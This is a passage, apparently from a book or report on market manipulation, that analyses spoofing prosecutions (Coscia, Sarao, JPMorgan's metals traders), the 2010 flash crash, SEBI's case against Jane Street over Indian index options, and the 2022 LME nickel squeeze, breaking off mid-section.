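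The first criminal conviction under this law came in November 2015, when a Chicago jury found the commodities trader Michael Coscia guilty. Judge Ripple (2017), in *USA v. Michael Coscia*, described one round of his trading in copper futures. Coscia offered five contracts at $3.2755 a pound, slightly above the market price. He then posted large orders to buy at $3.2740, $3.2745 and $3.2750, and someone bought his five contracts. Next he bid $3.2750 for five contracts and offered 184 contracts, first at $3.2770 and then at $3.2765. Someone sold him five, and he cancelled the large orders. A copper contract covers 25,000 pounds, so the difference of $0.0005 a pound earned him $62.50 in about two thirds of a second.

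Coscia's programs did this tens of thousands of times in several commodities over about ten weeks in 2011. They placed more than 450,000 large orders and earned him $1.4 million, or about $3 per large order. His advantage was an insight into how other traders behave. He told the CFTC he had noticed from watching the screen that there was more trading when one side of the market was larger than the other.

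The witnesses who testified to losses from Coscia's trading came from professional trading firms. A Citadel witness said the firm lost $480 to him in 400 milliseconds, and the founder of XTX Markets put his firm's losses in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. These firms' programs were among the fastest in the market, which probably made them easier to exploit, because Coscia needed others to react to his orders before he cancelled them.

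Coscia argued that his orders were real, since anyone could trade with them while they were open and many people did. He had at times risked up to $50 million on them. But the programmer who wrote his software testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy" and "pump" the market. The software cancelled the large orders after a set time, usually milliseconds, or as soon as the small order had traded or someone had traded with even part of a large one. A trader who wanted to sell fifty contracts would rarely cancel the rest after selling a few.

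His trading records supported this. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, 36 percent of his small orders traded, compared with 0.08 percent of his large ones. Less than 1 percent of his large orders stayed open for more than a second, whereas 65 percent of other high-frequency traders' large orders did. A compliance director at a second exchange testified that traders normally use orders of roughly one size and cancel them at one rate. Coscia was the only trader examined there who used two sizes with completely different cancellation rates.

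The judge sentenced Coscia to three years in prison. On appeal, he claimed that the law was too vague to distinguish him from other traders who cancel orders. Ripple answered that orders such as "fill-or-kill", which the exchange cancels unless it can fill them immediately and in full, are lawful because the trader wants them to trade, whereas Coscia never wanted his large orders to trade. The distinction is clear in principle, but it depends entirely on the trader's intent. Few spoofers describe their intent to a programmer, and even fewer leave a program to learn the strategy on its own.

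### Navinder Sarao

Coscia was already an experienced trader with custom software when he started spoofing. Navinder Sarao's case showed that a spoofer needs little else. Fortune (2016) reported that he traded from his parents' home near London's Heathrow Airport. He traded the E-mini, a future on the S&P 500 stock index and one of the most heavily traded contracts in the world.

In the Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016), Sarao admitted to spoofing from 2009 to 2014 and to gains of $12.9 million, which came from three techniques:

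| Technique | Times used | Gain | Gain per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers of sell orders that moved with the price | 3,653 | $9.67 million | $2,650 |
| Orders that kept returning to the back of the queue | 758 | $1.32 million | $1,740 |
| Single orders for 2,000 contracts | 802 | $1.88 million | $2,350 |

In the first technique, a program typically placed five large sell orders at successive prices, the nearest at least two price steps above the best offer. Whenever the best offer moved, the program moved all five orders by the same amount, usually within half a second, so they stayed visible to other traders but were unlikely to trade. On March 10, 2014, Sarao offered 1,500 contracts worth $140 million this way. The orders stood for almost an hour and a half without trading, far longer than Coscia's false orders lasted.

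The second technique exploited the exchange's rule that the oldest order at a given price is filled first and an order that grows loses its place. Each time someone joined the queue behind Sarao's order, his program added one contract to it, sending it to the back. His order could then stand at the best price, where it had the most influence, while the orders ahead of it would be filled first. In the third technique, he placed the largest order the exchange would accept at the best price, traded on the other side, and usually cancelled the large order within two seconds.

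Sarao could display orders worth hundreds of millions of dollars because he almost never had to honor them. A spoofer needs only enough capital for the small genuine trades and for the occasional spoof order that gets filled. Sarao was a dominant trader while his orders stood because he was skilled and because the exchange displayed orders he did not intend to trade on.

Liam Vaughan's book *Flash Crash* (2020) recounts that a day trader studying old order records spotted the pattern and reported it to the CFTC. In May 2014, Sarao told the British regulator that he "rarely" used orders that moved with the market, though he had placed nearly 20,000 of them. Police arrested him in April 2015, and he pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing in November 2016. He agreed to give up his $12.9 million gain, and a court also imposed a $25.7 million civil penalty and a permanent trading ban.

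Sentencing guidelines called for 78 to 97 months in prison. But Sarao, who had already spent four months in a London jail, had helped the government identify other cheats, and even the prosecutors asked the judge not to send him back to jail. In January 2020 she sentenced him to a year of home detention, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

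### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

Sarao is best known for his connection to May 6, 2010, when American stock indexes fell by 5 or 6 percent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The staffs of the CFTC and the SEC investigated and published a joint report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, that September, before anyone had charged Sarao.

Markets were already falling that afternoon because of worries about Greek debt. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge. The program was set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders bought some of these contracts and soon tried to resell them, largely to each other. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

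The E-mini fell 3 percent in about four minutes, starting at 2:41. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. Bids in the E-mini shrank to less than 1 percent of their morning level.

At 2:45:28 the exchange's computers automatically stopped E-mini trading for five seconds, as they do when they detect that the next trades would set off a chain of stop orders and push the price too far. Traders could place new orders during the pause, and buyers came back. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then recovered. Many individual stocks had no such pause and kept falling, and some traded at a penny. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 percent away from the stocks' prices shortly before.

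According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), Sarao's layering program ran for more than four hours and 25 minutes that day and changed its orders over 81,000 times, but only 81 contracts traded. The orders were worth between $170 million and more than $200 million before he cancelled them, and made up 20 to 29 percent of the sell side of the order book.

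On the crash itself, the regulator claims only that Sarao contributed to an extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders, which contributed to a sudden loss of liquidity, which in turn contributed to the crash. Sarao admitted this, but he was settling a case and had little to gain by disputing the economics.

The timing is hard to reconcile with a larger role for Sarao. He cancelled his layered orders at 2:40, just before the steepest part of the fall, and a false order has its main effect while other traders can see it. He had also run the program on May 4 and 5, and used it thousands of times in all, but only one flash crash occurred. Meanwhile, the mutual fund company was making real sales about twenty times the size of Sarao's displayed orders.

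Kirilenko, Kyle, Samadi and Tuzun, in *The Flash Crash* (2017), studied records that identify the account behind every E-mini trade on May 6 and the three days before. They found that high-frequency traders did not change their usual behavior when prices collapsed. These traders normally hold small positions for short periods, and they were neither able nor willing to absorb such a large sale. The study supports the official account, in which one big seller overwhelmed a market with too few buyers, but it was not designed to test for spoofing. In *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin judged it highly unlikely that Sarao's orders caused the crash.

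Four hours of spoof sell orders may well have discouraged some buyers and left the market a little weaker by 2:40, but nobody has shown that the crash would have been milder without them.

### JPMorgan's metals desk

While Coscia and Sarao mostly used programs, the precious metals traders at JPMorgan entered their orders by hand. Prosecutors alleged that human traders like them took up spoofing to gain an advantage over algorithms they could no longer match for speed. Christopher Jordan, one of the JPMorgan traders, told the FBI that he spoofed "to mislead the market, to outperform the algorithms" and to get good prices for his boss.

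The scheme ran from 2008 to 2016. To buy gold, for example, a trader would place an "iceberg" order, which displays only a small part of its size, and then place large visible sell orders that the trader didn't want filled. Exchanges offer iceberg orders so that a big buyer can avoid alarming other traders. At that time, CME's screens displayed only the ten best bids and ten best offers, so a few visible orders could considerably change what other traders saw.

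A finance expert examined 100 episodes for the trial of Michael Nowak, who ran the desk, and Gregg Smith, its top gold trader. Judge Kirsch (2025), in *United States v. Michael Nowak*, gives the share of contracts in each kind of order that traded:

| Trader | Genuine orders | Spoof orders |
|---|---|---|
| Smith | 79.11% | 0.18% |
| Nowak | 90.11% | 0.22% |

Smith and Nowak barely disputed the pattern. They argued that it was consistent with innocent trading and that nobody could prove what they had intended. Three former colleagues who had admitted to spoofing testified against them, rather than a programmer, as in Coscia's case. John Edmonds, who sat next to them, said that they spoofed several times a day and had taught him how. Smith told him that "size moves the market", and complained when other traders filled his false orders. Another colleague once saw Smith throw his glasses at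 the screen when this happened, which suggests that he did not want those orders filled.

JPMorgan had been slow to stop the traders from spoofing. CME began investigating Smith only after another market participant complained. When the bank's compliance officials warned the traders about spoofing, Smith told a colleague, "There goes the business." Before one compliance review, Nowak reminded a trader that "every order we placed, we intended to trade."

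JPMorgan admitted wire fraud in September 2020 and paid more than $920 million. That amount also covered misconduct in Treasury notes, bonds and futures, and much of it was punishment, so it is a poor measure of what the metals desk earned. The Department of Justice's *Former J.P. Morgan Precious Metals Traders Sentenced to Prison* puts other traders' losses from the metals scheme at over $10 million, across tens of thousands of trading sequences. That works out at a few hundred dollars per sequence at most.

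The jury in Smith and Nowak's trial deliberated for more than a week and at one point reported a deadlock. In August 2022 it convicted both men of fraud, spoofing and attempted price manipulation but acquitted them of racketeering. *Two Former JPMorgan Precious Metals Traders Convicted in Spoofing Scheme* (Stellmach, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) calls racketeering a rare theory for such a case. Smith was sentenced to two years in prison and Nowak to a year and a day. A separate jury convicted Jordan of wire fraud. He had left trading in August 2010, too early for prosecutors to use the ban on spoofing against him, and neither his employers' rules nor CME's had mentioned spoofing by name.

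All three appealed and lost in August 2025. They argued mainly that spoofing isn't fraud, because everyone who traded with them got the futures contract they had agreed to, at the agreed price. Some appeals courts had accepted similar reasoning in other fraud cases. But the Supreme Court had rejected it three months earlier in *Kousisis v. United States*, ruling that fraud does not require the victim to lose money as long as a significant lie induced the deal. Kirsch added that a spoofer's lie reaches its victims through the market, much like a false statement that inflates a company's share price.

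Smith and Nowak also argued that they had intended to cancel their large orders only if the small order on the other side traded first. Market makers often do this honestly, placing orders on both sides and withdrawing one when the other trades. The appeals court agreed that a trader who is willing to trade under some conditions does not intend to cancel. But the trial judge had already told the jury this, and the jury had concluded that Smith and Nowak never wanted the large orders to trade. A market maker who would be content with either trade is acting legally. Because a spoofer can place the same pair of orders, a court has to tell the two apart by the size of the orders and what happens to them over many repetitions.

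The CFTC's own case against Smith and Nowak ended in December 2025. FX News Group's *CFTC lawsuit against former JPMorgan traders comes to an end* reported that Smith agreed to pay another $200,000.

### Smaller cases in 2026

Prosecutors have since charged traders with spoofing in much smaller markets. In June 2026 Mingran Wang, founder of the hedge fund Greenroots Capital Management, pleaded guilty to securities fraud for spoofing more than 3,000 times, which made about $1.3 million. The 2010 ban covers only futures and related markets, so stock cases like this one rely on older laws against fraud and manipulation. Wang faced up to five years in prison, and the court set his sentencing for September 30.

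According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, Wang traded over 150 thinly traded American Depositary Receipts, US-traded certificates that represent shares in foreign companies, between 2021 and 2024. Few people post orders in such securities, so even a small order can become the best bid or offer. On two days in January 2023, Wang accounted for all the trading in one of these receipts. He could dominate his markets with very small orders, whereas Sarao had needed nearly $200 million in orders to make up a fifth of one side of the E-mini's book.

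Wang also took more care to hide his spoofing. According to the government, he placed his false orders through one broker and his genuine ones through another, often in his wife's name, so neither firm could see both sets of orders. His notes included instructions to "[r]andomize the pattern as much as possible" and to spoof less often even if he earned less. Investigators found the notes on his computer, and they became evidence of his intent.

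Other recent penalties have been lighter. In May 2026 the trader Sidney Lebental agreed to pay $200,000 and stop trading futures for a month to settle CFTC allegations of spoofing in Treasury futures, which he did not admit (Bloomberg Law, *New York Trader to Pay CFTC $200,000 Over Alleged Spoofing*, 2026). China also punishes traders who place large orders without intending to trade. The Chinese financial site Eastmoney (2026) reported that in October 2026 the regulator in Guangdong took back 1.58 million yuan from a futures trader who had placed and cancelled such orders for a year, and fined him three times that amount.

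### How common is spoofing?

Court cases are poor evidence of how common or profitable spoofing is, because the defendants are not typical spoofers. Prosecutors need hundreds or thousands of repetitions to show a convincing pattern, so someone who spoofs once a week will probably escape. Intent is easier to prove when the trader talked to colleagues, commissioned software or kept notes. Prosecutors also have more reason to pursue large gains than small ones, which makes spoofing look more profitable than it usually is. But the most successful spoofers may never have been caught.

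Records that link every order in a market to an account provide better evidence. *Microstructure-Based Manipulation* (Lee, Eom and Park, 2013) uses such records from the Korea Exchange. At the time, the exchange displayed the total number of shares that traders wanted to buy and sell, but only the best few prices. A trader could therefore raise the displayed total by placing a huge order so far from the market price that it was almost certain not to trade. The study looked for unusually large, distant orders that a trader followed with an order on the other side and then withdrew. These orders were most common in small, volatile, low-priced stocks, and the traders who placed them made substantial profits.

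After the exchange stopped displaying the totals, these orders became much rarer. This is good evidence that many of them were meant to deceive, since honest traders would have had little reason to stop. It also suggests that an exchange can reduce spoofing by changing what it displays, as some batch auctions do. But the results cover one form of spoofing under an unusual rule more than twenty years ago, so we can't use them to estimate how much spoofing there is in American futures today.

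Later researchers have built programs to detect spoofing, often by comparing new trading with that of known offenders. *Detecting Layering and Spoofing in Markets* (Do and Putniņš, 2023) uses prosecuted cases to identify patterns that manipulators leave in order records. Such programs can help an exchange decide whom to investigate, but because they are based on traders who were caught, they are likely to recognize another Coscia much sooner than a spoofer who keeps no notes.

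## Jane Street and the Indian index options market

In July 2025 the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the country's stock market regulator, accused Jane Street of trading bank shares to move an index and profiting from a much larger position in options on that index. The alleged manipulation used real trades, whereas a spoofer places orders it does not want filled. Jane Street says its trading was ordinary arbitrage, and no tribunal has yet ruled on the charge.

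### A small market under a very large one

The Bank Nifty index tracked the shares of twelve Indian banks. A call option on it pays out if the index finishes above an agreed level, called the strike, and a put option pays out if it finishes below. The exchange settles both in cash, using average share prices from the last half hour of trading. In 2023 and for most of 2024, some Bank Nifty options expired every week.

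*SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025), reproduced by the National Stock Exchange of India, compares trading in Bank Nifty options with trading in the index's twelve shares on January 17, 2024, an expiry day. SEBI, India's securities regulator, weights each option by how much its price moves with the index, so an option that moves half as much as the index counts as half. By this measure, turnover in the options was 353 times turnover in the shares. About 1.6 million people and firms traded the options, but only 4,675 traded all three of the largest bank shares.

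Options close to expiry are popular because they are cheap. In SEBI's example, one rupee buys one-day options that gain and lose as much as a 100-rupee share. But SEBI found that 93 percent of more than ten million individual traders in futures and options lost money over three years.

Traders priced the options from an index of bank shares, and the market for those shares was much smaller than the options market. In Kyle's model, a better-informed firm can earn more when there is more uninformed trading, and here there was an enormous amount. Jane Street could therefore have made a great deal of money without manipulating anything. But a firm that could move the prices of the bank shares could also change the value of a far larger quantity of options.

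### Moving the price that settles a bet

Kumar and Seppi (1992), in *Futures Manipulation with "Cash Settlement"*, showed how a trader with no private information can profit from manipulating cash-settled futures. In their model, the trader first builds up a futures position while nobody has private information about the asset. Market makers have little reason to fear trading with someone better informed, so the trader can build the position at little cost. Later, the trader buys or sells the asset itself to move the price that settles the futures. By then some people do have private information, and market makers adjust the price because any order might reflect it. They can't correct for the manipulation because they don't know whether the trader wants the price to rise or fall.

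A simplified calculation shows why the size of the position matters so much. Suppose a trader will gain if a share price falls, and its derivatives cover y shares. It sells x actual shares, which lowers the price by λ for each share sold. The derivatives gain λx for each of the y shares they cover, and the trader loses λx on each of the x shares it sells too cheaply. Its profit is

λx × (y − x)

The trader does best by selling half as many shares as its derivatives cover. This earns λy²/4, where y is the number of shares the derivatives cover and λ is the fall in price per share sold. If the derivatives cover 100,000 shares and each thousand shares sold lowers the price by one cent, the trader sells 50,000 shares and lowers the price by 50 cents. It loses $25,000 on the shares and gains $50,000 on the derivatives, for a net profit of $25,000. Doubling the derivatives position would quadruple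 the profit. Kumar and Seppi found that the profit disappears as more manipulators compete.

Two American cases had the same structure. In one, Amaranth sold natural gas futures while holding swaps that gained from a lower price. The futures and swaps traded in different places under different rules, and two regulators pursued Amaranth. An appeals court threw out the federal energy regulator's $30 million fine against Amaranth's trader Brian Hunter, because only the CFTC had authority over futures. Amaranth paid the CFTC $7.5 million, and Hunter later paid the agency $750,000.

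Optiver used contracts to trade oil and gasoline futures at the day's settlement price before that price was known. In March 2007, according to the CFTC, it would, for example, buy these contracts and then sell the same number of ordinary futures shortly before and during the closing minutes that determined the settlement price. Its sales pushed that price down, so it paid less for the futures it bought through the contracts than it received for the ones it sold. The CFTC alleged that Optiver tried to manipulate prices 19 times and succeeded at least five times. Optiver paid $14 million in 2012 to settle the case.

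### January 17, 2024, leg by leg

SEBI examined this day most closely because it was Jane Street's most profitable day in Bank Nifty options during the period. The amounts are in crore. One crore is 10 million rupees, which was worth about $104,000 in October 2026.

Bank Nifty opened 3.2 percent below the previous day's close, a fall that the press attributed to disappointing results from HDFC Bank. Jane Street then traded as follows:

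| | Bank shares and futures | Bank Nifty options |
|---|---|---|
| 9:15 to 11:47 | Bought Rs 4,370 crore | Added a bet on a fall, equivalent to selling Rs 32,115 crore of the index |
| 11:49 to 15:30 | Sold Rs 5,372 crore | Closed part of the position and let the rest expire |
| Result for the day | Lost Rs 61.6 crore | Gained Rs 734.93 crore |

The options bet was to buy puts and sell calls. At 9:22, a put with a strike of 47,200 cost about 200 rupees and a call with the same strike sold for 186. A minute before the close, the put was worth 1,135 rupees and the call almost nothing. A trader who had bought the put and sold the call would have made about 1,120 rupees while the index fell 1,105 points, so the pair behaves like a short position in the index.

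SEBI says Jane Street bought shares in the morning to hold the index up, which made calls expensive and puts cheap, so the firm could sell calls and buy puts at good prices. In the afternoon it sold the shares, which pushed the index down and made the puts more valuable. On this account, the Rs 61.6 crore was the cost of the scheme. It was only 0.19 percent of the options position, so the firm would have recovered it by getting option prices that were 0.19 percent better.

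Jane Street was large enough to matter. It made 15 to 25 percent of all purchases in most of the shares while it was active in them, and it was by far the largest net buyer that morning. In the first eight minutes, it bought Rs 572 crore of shares and futures in the six biggest banks, and the index rose by about 600 points. Over the same eight minutes, it increased its bet on a fall by Rs 8,751 crore.

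### How far did Jane Street move the index?

SEBI's main measure of price impact compares each trade with the trade before it, then adds up the differences. For ICICI Bank shares that morning, Jane Street's trades raised the price by 1,653 rupees on this measure, and everyone else's lowered it by 1,659. But the shares traded at only about 990 rupees and fell by about 6. The totals are so large because a buyer who accepts the ask just after someone else has sold at the bid is credited with raising the price by the whole spread, and this can happen thousands of times with no lasting change in the price. The measure is good evidence that Jane Street was trading in a hurry, but poor evidence of how far the firm moved the price.

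The square-root law gives a better, though still rough, estimate. If we assume daily volatility of 2 percent and use the higher figure for Apple shares as the constant, Jane Street's purchases in the first eight minutes would have raised the index by about 60 points, a tenth of the actual rise. All its purchases that morning would have raised the index by about 160 points, or 0.34 percent. A rise of that size would be worth at most Rs 110 crore on an options position of Rs 32,115 crore.

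The alleged scheme could therefore have covered its own costs, but the morning's price impact would explain only a small part of the Rs 735 crore profit. Most of it would have come from correctly betting that the index would fall. But the price-impact law describes average orders, and prices may move more when the market has just opened or when other traders follow a large buyer.

### The arbitrage explanation

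Business Standard's *Jane Street should explain trading strategies, Sebi tells SAT in hearing* (2026) reports that Jane Street calls its trades conventional index arbitrage, which means profiting from a gap between two prices of the same thing. If options imply a higher price for the index than its bank shares do, an arbitrageur can sell the index through options, buy the shares and collect the difference at expiry.

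We can check whether this opportunity existed by using options prices from the order. Buying a call and selling a put with the same strike amounts to buying the index, at the strike plus the call price minus the put price. With a strike of 47,000, this gives:

| End of minute | Index from share prices | Index implied by options | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:15 | 46,814 | 47,335 | 521 |
| 9:18 | 47,060 | 47,178 | 118 |
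| 9:20 | 47,144 | 47,237 | 93 |
| 9:22 | 47,177 | 47,187 | 10 |

These are the last trades in each minute, so the prices are not exactly simultaneous, but a gap of 521 points is too large to dismiss for that reason. Options traders were already expecting a rebound, and anyone who noticed the gap had good reason to buy the shares and sell the options. This supports Jane Street's explanation and offers another reason for the 600-point rise, since other arbitrageurs could profit from the same gap. It also weakens SEBI's claim that the rising index misled options traders, at least for the opening minutes, because options prices already implied a higher index than share prices did.

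The sizes of the trades fit an arbitrage much less well. The two sides should be about equal, but Jane Street's options bet grew by 15 times as much as its share purchases in those eight minutes, and by more than seven times as much over the morning. In August 2024, the firm told SEBI that the share trades served to "remove unwanted delta", meaning exposure to movements in the index. But the purchases offset only about a seventh of the exposure to a rising index that it was adding through options. Unless it had other hedges, most of the position was a bet that the index would fall.

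Jane Street's selling that day is also hard to explain as arbitrage. An arbitrageur whose options settle at the average price of the last half hour would normally sell its shares during that half hour. Jane Street began selling at 11:49, and its options bet kept growing until 13:53, when it reached Rs 46,621 crore. It was therefore reducing its hedge while the exposure it was hedging grew.

SEBI's argument that the share trades made no economic sense by themselves is weaker. One side of an arbitrage usually loses money, so judging that side alone makes the trader seem irrational. A more useful test is the one Pirrong applied to Ferruzzi, which here is whether the trades would have made sense if Jane Street had been unable to influence prices. Buying shares at 9:15 would have passed this test. Whether it still made sense at 10:30 depends on whether the gap had reopened, which the order's table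 of options prices doesn't show because it skips from 9:22 to the end of the day.

### The second alleged pattern

SEBI calls the January trading "intraday index manipulation" and says it found the same pattern on 14 other days. It calls the other pattern "extended marking the close", in which the firm traded heavily near the end of an expiry day in whichever direction would help its options, rather than buying first and then selling.

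On July 10, 2024, Jane Street sold Rs 2,800 crore of bank shares, futures on those shares and index futures between 14:30 and 15:30. In the same hour, its options bet on a fall grew from Rs 27,225 crore to Rs 44,154 crore. Arbitrage does not easily explain this, because the sales and the options position would both gain from the same fall. The pattern resembles the one in Kumar and Seppi's model.

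The evidence that the selling lowered the index is thin, however. In SEBI's own data, Bank Nifty futures were higher when Jane Street finished selling them, seconds before the close, than when it started (52,312 against 52,283), although SEBI describes a sharp fall in the index late in the session. The price might have risen further without the sales. Only Rs 163 crore of the sales were of actual shares, whose prices determine the settlement, so most of any effect would have had to come through the futures market.

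In February 2025, on SEBI's instructions, the exchange warned Jane Street to avoid large options positions and this kind of trading. The firm replied that it would follow the rules. SEBI says Jane Street marked the close on three more days that May, this time in options on the broader Nifty index. On May 15, its options position went from a Rs 17,126 crore bet on a fall to a Rs 38,297 crore bet on a rise. From 13:26 it also bought Rs 4,911 crore of futures on the index's shares and Rs 2,505 crore of index futures. SEBI cited these trades as a reason to act at once.

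### What SEBI counts as unlawful

Jane Street made Rs 43,289 crore from index options in India between January 2023 and March 2025. Losses elsewhere, mainly in stock futures, reduced its total profit to Rs 36,502 crore. The alleged unlawful gains are a much smaller amount:

| Alleged pattern | Days | Options profit |
|---|---|---|
| Intraday, Bank Nifty | 15 | Rs 3,914 crore |
| Marking the close, Bank Nifty | 3 | Rs 560 crore |
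| Marking the close, Nifty (May 2025) | 3 | Rs 370 crore |
| Total | 21 | Rs 4,843.57 crore |

SEBI counts all of the options profit on those days, not just the part that came from moving prices. It also refuses to subtract the Rs 199.7 crore that Jane Street lost on shares and futures on the 15 intraday days, because it treats the loss as an expense of the scheme. Indian law supports the refusal, but the total is a poor estimate of what manipulation earned. It includes, for example, any profit the firm made by correctly predicting a fall that would have happened anyway.

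SEBI started with Jane Street's 30 most profitable days in Bank Nifty options, then looked for suspicious trading on the expiry days among them. It found the same pattern 15 times, which suggests a deliberate strategy. But because SEBI selected profitable days, we don't know how often the firm traded this way and made little or nothing. Knowing that would help to tell a reliable scheme from a risky bet. SEBI says it has yet to investigate other days and indexes, so the total could also rise.

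The traders who took the other side of the options lost the money. SEBI emphasizes small investors, and there must have been many among the 1.6 million participants. But the order does not show how much of the Rs 4,843.57 crore came from them and how much came from other professional firms.

### How SEBI noticed, and what Jane Street says now

SEBI began to investigate after reading press reports about a lawsuit, rather than because its own surveillance had found the trades. In April 2024, Jane Street was in court with Millennium, a rival firm, over an allegedly stolen trading strategy, and a hearing revealed that the strategy concerned India.

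Jane Street argues that the early investigations cleared it. *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation* (Kochuveedan, 2026) reports what the firm's lawyer said about two reviews covering January 2023 to April 2024, one by the exchange in November 2024 and one by SEBI's surveillance department that December. According to the lawyer, the exchange could not establish that Jane Street's share trading had influenced the index in 48 of the instances it examined.

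Twelve of the 21 days in the order fall in that period, including January 17. If the reviews found nothing wrong with the trading on those days, SEBI should explain why it later disagreed. The order says the exchange submitted a report but does not give the report's conclusions. However, a review that fails to establish an influence has not ruled one out. The reviews also did not cover the trades of July 2024 or May 2025, which are harder to explain as arbitrage.

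Jane Street's lawyer has also argued that the index stocks rose when the firm sold, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026). The futures prices of July 10 fit that description. This does not disprove manipulation, because a seller can hold back a price that is rising for other reasons. But SEBI can't infer manipulation from the direction of the index alone.

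SEBI issued the order on July 3, 2025 without hearing Jane Street first. The order barred the firm from the market until it deposited the Rs 4,843.57 crore in escrow. SEBI lifted the ban that month after the firm made the deposit. Jane Street had not resumed trading in India by October 2026.

Since then the two sides have argued mostly about documents. Jane Street wants the earlier surveillance report, SEBI's correspondence with the exchange, and order records that identify who it traded with. SEBI replies that it has already handed over more than ten gigabytes of data, and that the counterparties are irrelevant because it does not allege collusion. Identifying them could still help show who lost the money. SEBI's lawyer told the Securities Appellate Tribunal on October 6, 2026 that the regulator would probably cancel its order against Jane Street if the firm could show that it had not manipulated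 the market.

On October 21 the tribunal finished hearing the appeal and reserved its decision, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026). That decision concerns only which records the firm may see. SEBI told the tribunal that it was still investigating the trading itself.

### Fewer expiries and smaller positions

The rules had left two gaps. Foreign investors in India may not buy and sell the same shares within a day, but Jane Street had set up an Indian company that could. SEBI concedes that this did not specifically break the rule. The exchange also noted in its warning letter that the firm's exposure to the index was abnormally large while its net number of open contracts was small. A limit on the number of contracts can miss such a position because it counts an option that moves closely with the index the same as one that hardly moves.

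SEBI had started restricting index options trading before it accused Jane Street. Under rules it announced in October 2024, each exchange could offer weekly options on only one index. The National Stock Exchange kept weekly options on the Nifty and ended those on the Bank Nifty that November. SEBI also raised the minimum contract size and required more margin from options sellers on expiry days.

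In May 2025, India's securities regulator, SEBI, decided to measure positions by their exposure to the index, and limited a trader's net position in options on one index to Rs 1,500 crore at the end of the day. It also restricted expiries to Tuesdays and Thursdays. From October 2025, a second limit of Rs 5,000 crore applied during the day. Exchanges check positions against this limit at least four times a day at random, including once between 14:45 and 15:30.

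The Rs 5,000 crore limit is about a ninth of Jane Street's largest position on January 17. In the simplified calculation above, profit grows with the square of the position, so cutting the position to a ninth would remove about 99 percent of the profit. The limit would be less effective against a group that could split its position among several companies without the exchange adding their positions together.

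The first changes seem to have reduced trading. SEBI reported in July 2025 that about 20 percent fewer individuals had traded derivatives between December 2024 and May 2025 than a year earlier. Yet 91 percent of individual traders still lost money in the financial year that ended in March 2025, and their combined losses were larger than the year before. The alleged trades of May 2025 came after weekly Bank Nifty options had ended, which suggests that removing one weekly contract moved the activity to another. Jane Street had stopped trading in India by the time the intraday limit took effect, so its trades cannot be used to judge whether the limit works.

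SEBI has since found a similar pattern in individual stocks. The New Indian Express' *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation* (2026) reports that in September it acted against two related companies that had allegedly used futures trades to distort the prices of smaller, less liquid stocks and profit from options on them. A much smaller trader can move the prices of such stocks, so limits designed for positions as large as Jane Street's may not prevent this.

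## Nickel in London in 2022 and the limits of trading halts

In March 2022, the Chinese metals company Tsingshan, unlike Jane Street, could no longer choose when to build or close its positions. It had sold a huge amount of nickel short on and around the London Metal Exchange (LME), and when the price began to rise, other traders knew it might have to buy. The price more than tripled in little over a day. The exchange then stopped trading and cancelled a morning's trades worth about $12 billion.

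### A hedge in the wrong metal

Tsingshan makes nickel pig iron, an impure form of nickel used in stainless steel. It has no futures market, so producers often hedge with the LME contract, which accepts only nickel that is at least 99.8 percent pure. The hedge fails if only refined nickel rises in price, because the producer loses money on its futures while its own product gains little value. By March 3, after Russia invaded Ukraine and traders began to fear sanctions on Russian nickel, refined nickel cost $6,700 a tonne more than the nickel in Chinese pig iron. Fastmarkets' *Accountability still in question over LME nickel saga* points out that Tsingshan also could not deliver its own output against the contract.

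Press reports at the time put Tsingshan's short position at about 150,000 tonnes, with only around a fifth of it on the exchange. The rest was in private contracts with banks, which sold LME futures as a hedge. The exchange could see these futures but not whose position had led the banks to sell them.

The consultancy Oliver Wyman later examined trading records from both markets, and the London Metal Exchange published the consultancy's findings with its *LME Group Response to Oliver Wyman Independent Review* (2023). The review names no traders. It found four with short positions of 78,000 to 144,000 tonnes each, and one large trader had spread its position across twelve brokers and banks. The largest position was a long position of 162,000 tonnes.

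Existing limits did not prevent this. UK rules let one client hold up to 80,200 contracts of six tonnes each for later delivery, equal to about a sixth of the world's annual nickel use. The exchange could question anyone with more than 6,000 contracts, but it usually did so only when the contracts all had the same delivery date, because it was looking for corners.

Other traders knew more about large positions in the market than the exchange's rules required anyone to disclose. On February 14, Bloomberg reported that Tsingshan had a large short position and that an unnamed stockpiler held at least half the nickel in LME warehouses. Those stocks fell from 173,000 tonnes in September to 80,000 by late February.

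### From $30,000 to $100,000

The squeeze began on Friday, March 4, when smaller producers and traders bought back their short positions. Nickel rose 7.4 percent that day, while aluminium, which Russia also exports, hardly moved. Trading resumed at 1:00 a.m. London time on Monday.

| London time | Price per tonne | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| March 7, 1:00 | $29,770 | Trading opens and small short sellers hurry to buy |
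| 7:00 | $36,000 | Brokers are about to receive a record $5.1 billion margin call |
| 13:14 | $46,850 | The exchange's clearing house soon stops making further calls that day |
| 19:00 | $50,300 | Trading closes |
| March 8, 4:49 | $60,000 | Staff in Hong Kong switch off the price bands |
| 5:44 | $70,000 | The steepest part of the rise begins |
| 6:08 | $101,365 | The price peaks |
| 6:33 | $80,010 | Two large buyers have stopped buying |
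| 8:15 | About $80,000 | The exchange suspends trading |

Each rise in the price led to margin calls, which led to more buying. On March 7 and 8, two clients alone missed more than $2 billion of payments on private contracts. When a client stopped paying, its bank still had its own short futures on the exchange and could no longer count on the client to cover the loss, so it bought the futures back. Brokers and banks trading for their own accounts did 46 percent of the buying between March 4 and March 8. Most of that share came from firms whose clients had missed large margin calls.

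As the squeeze went on, less and less buying was enough to move the price:

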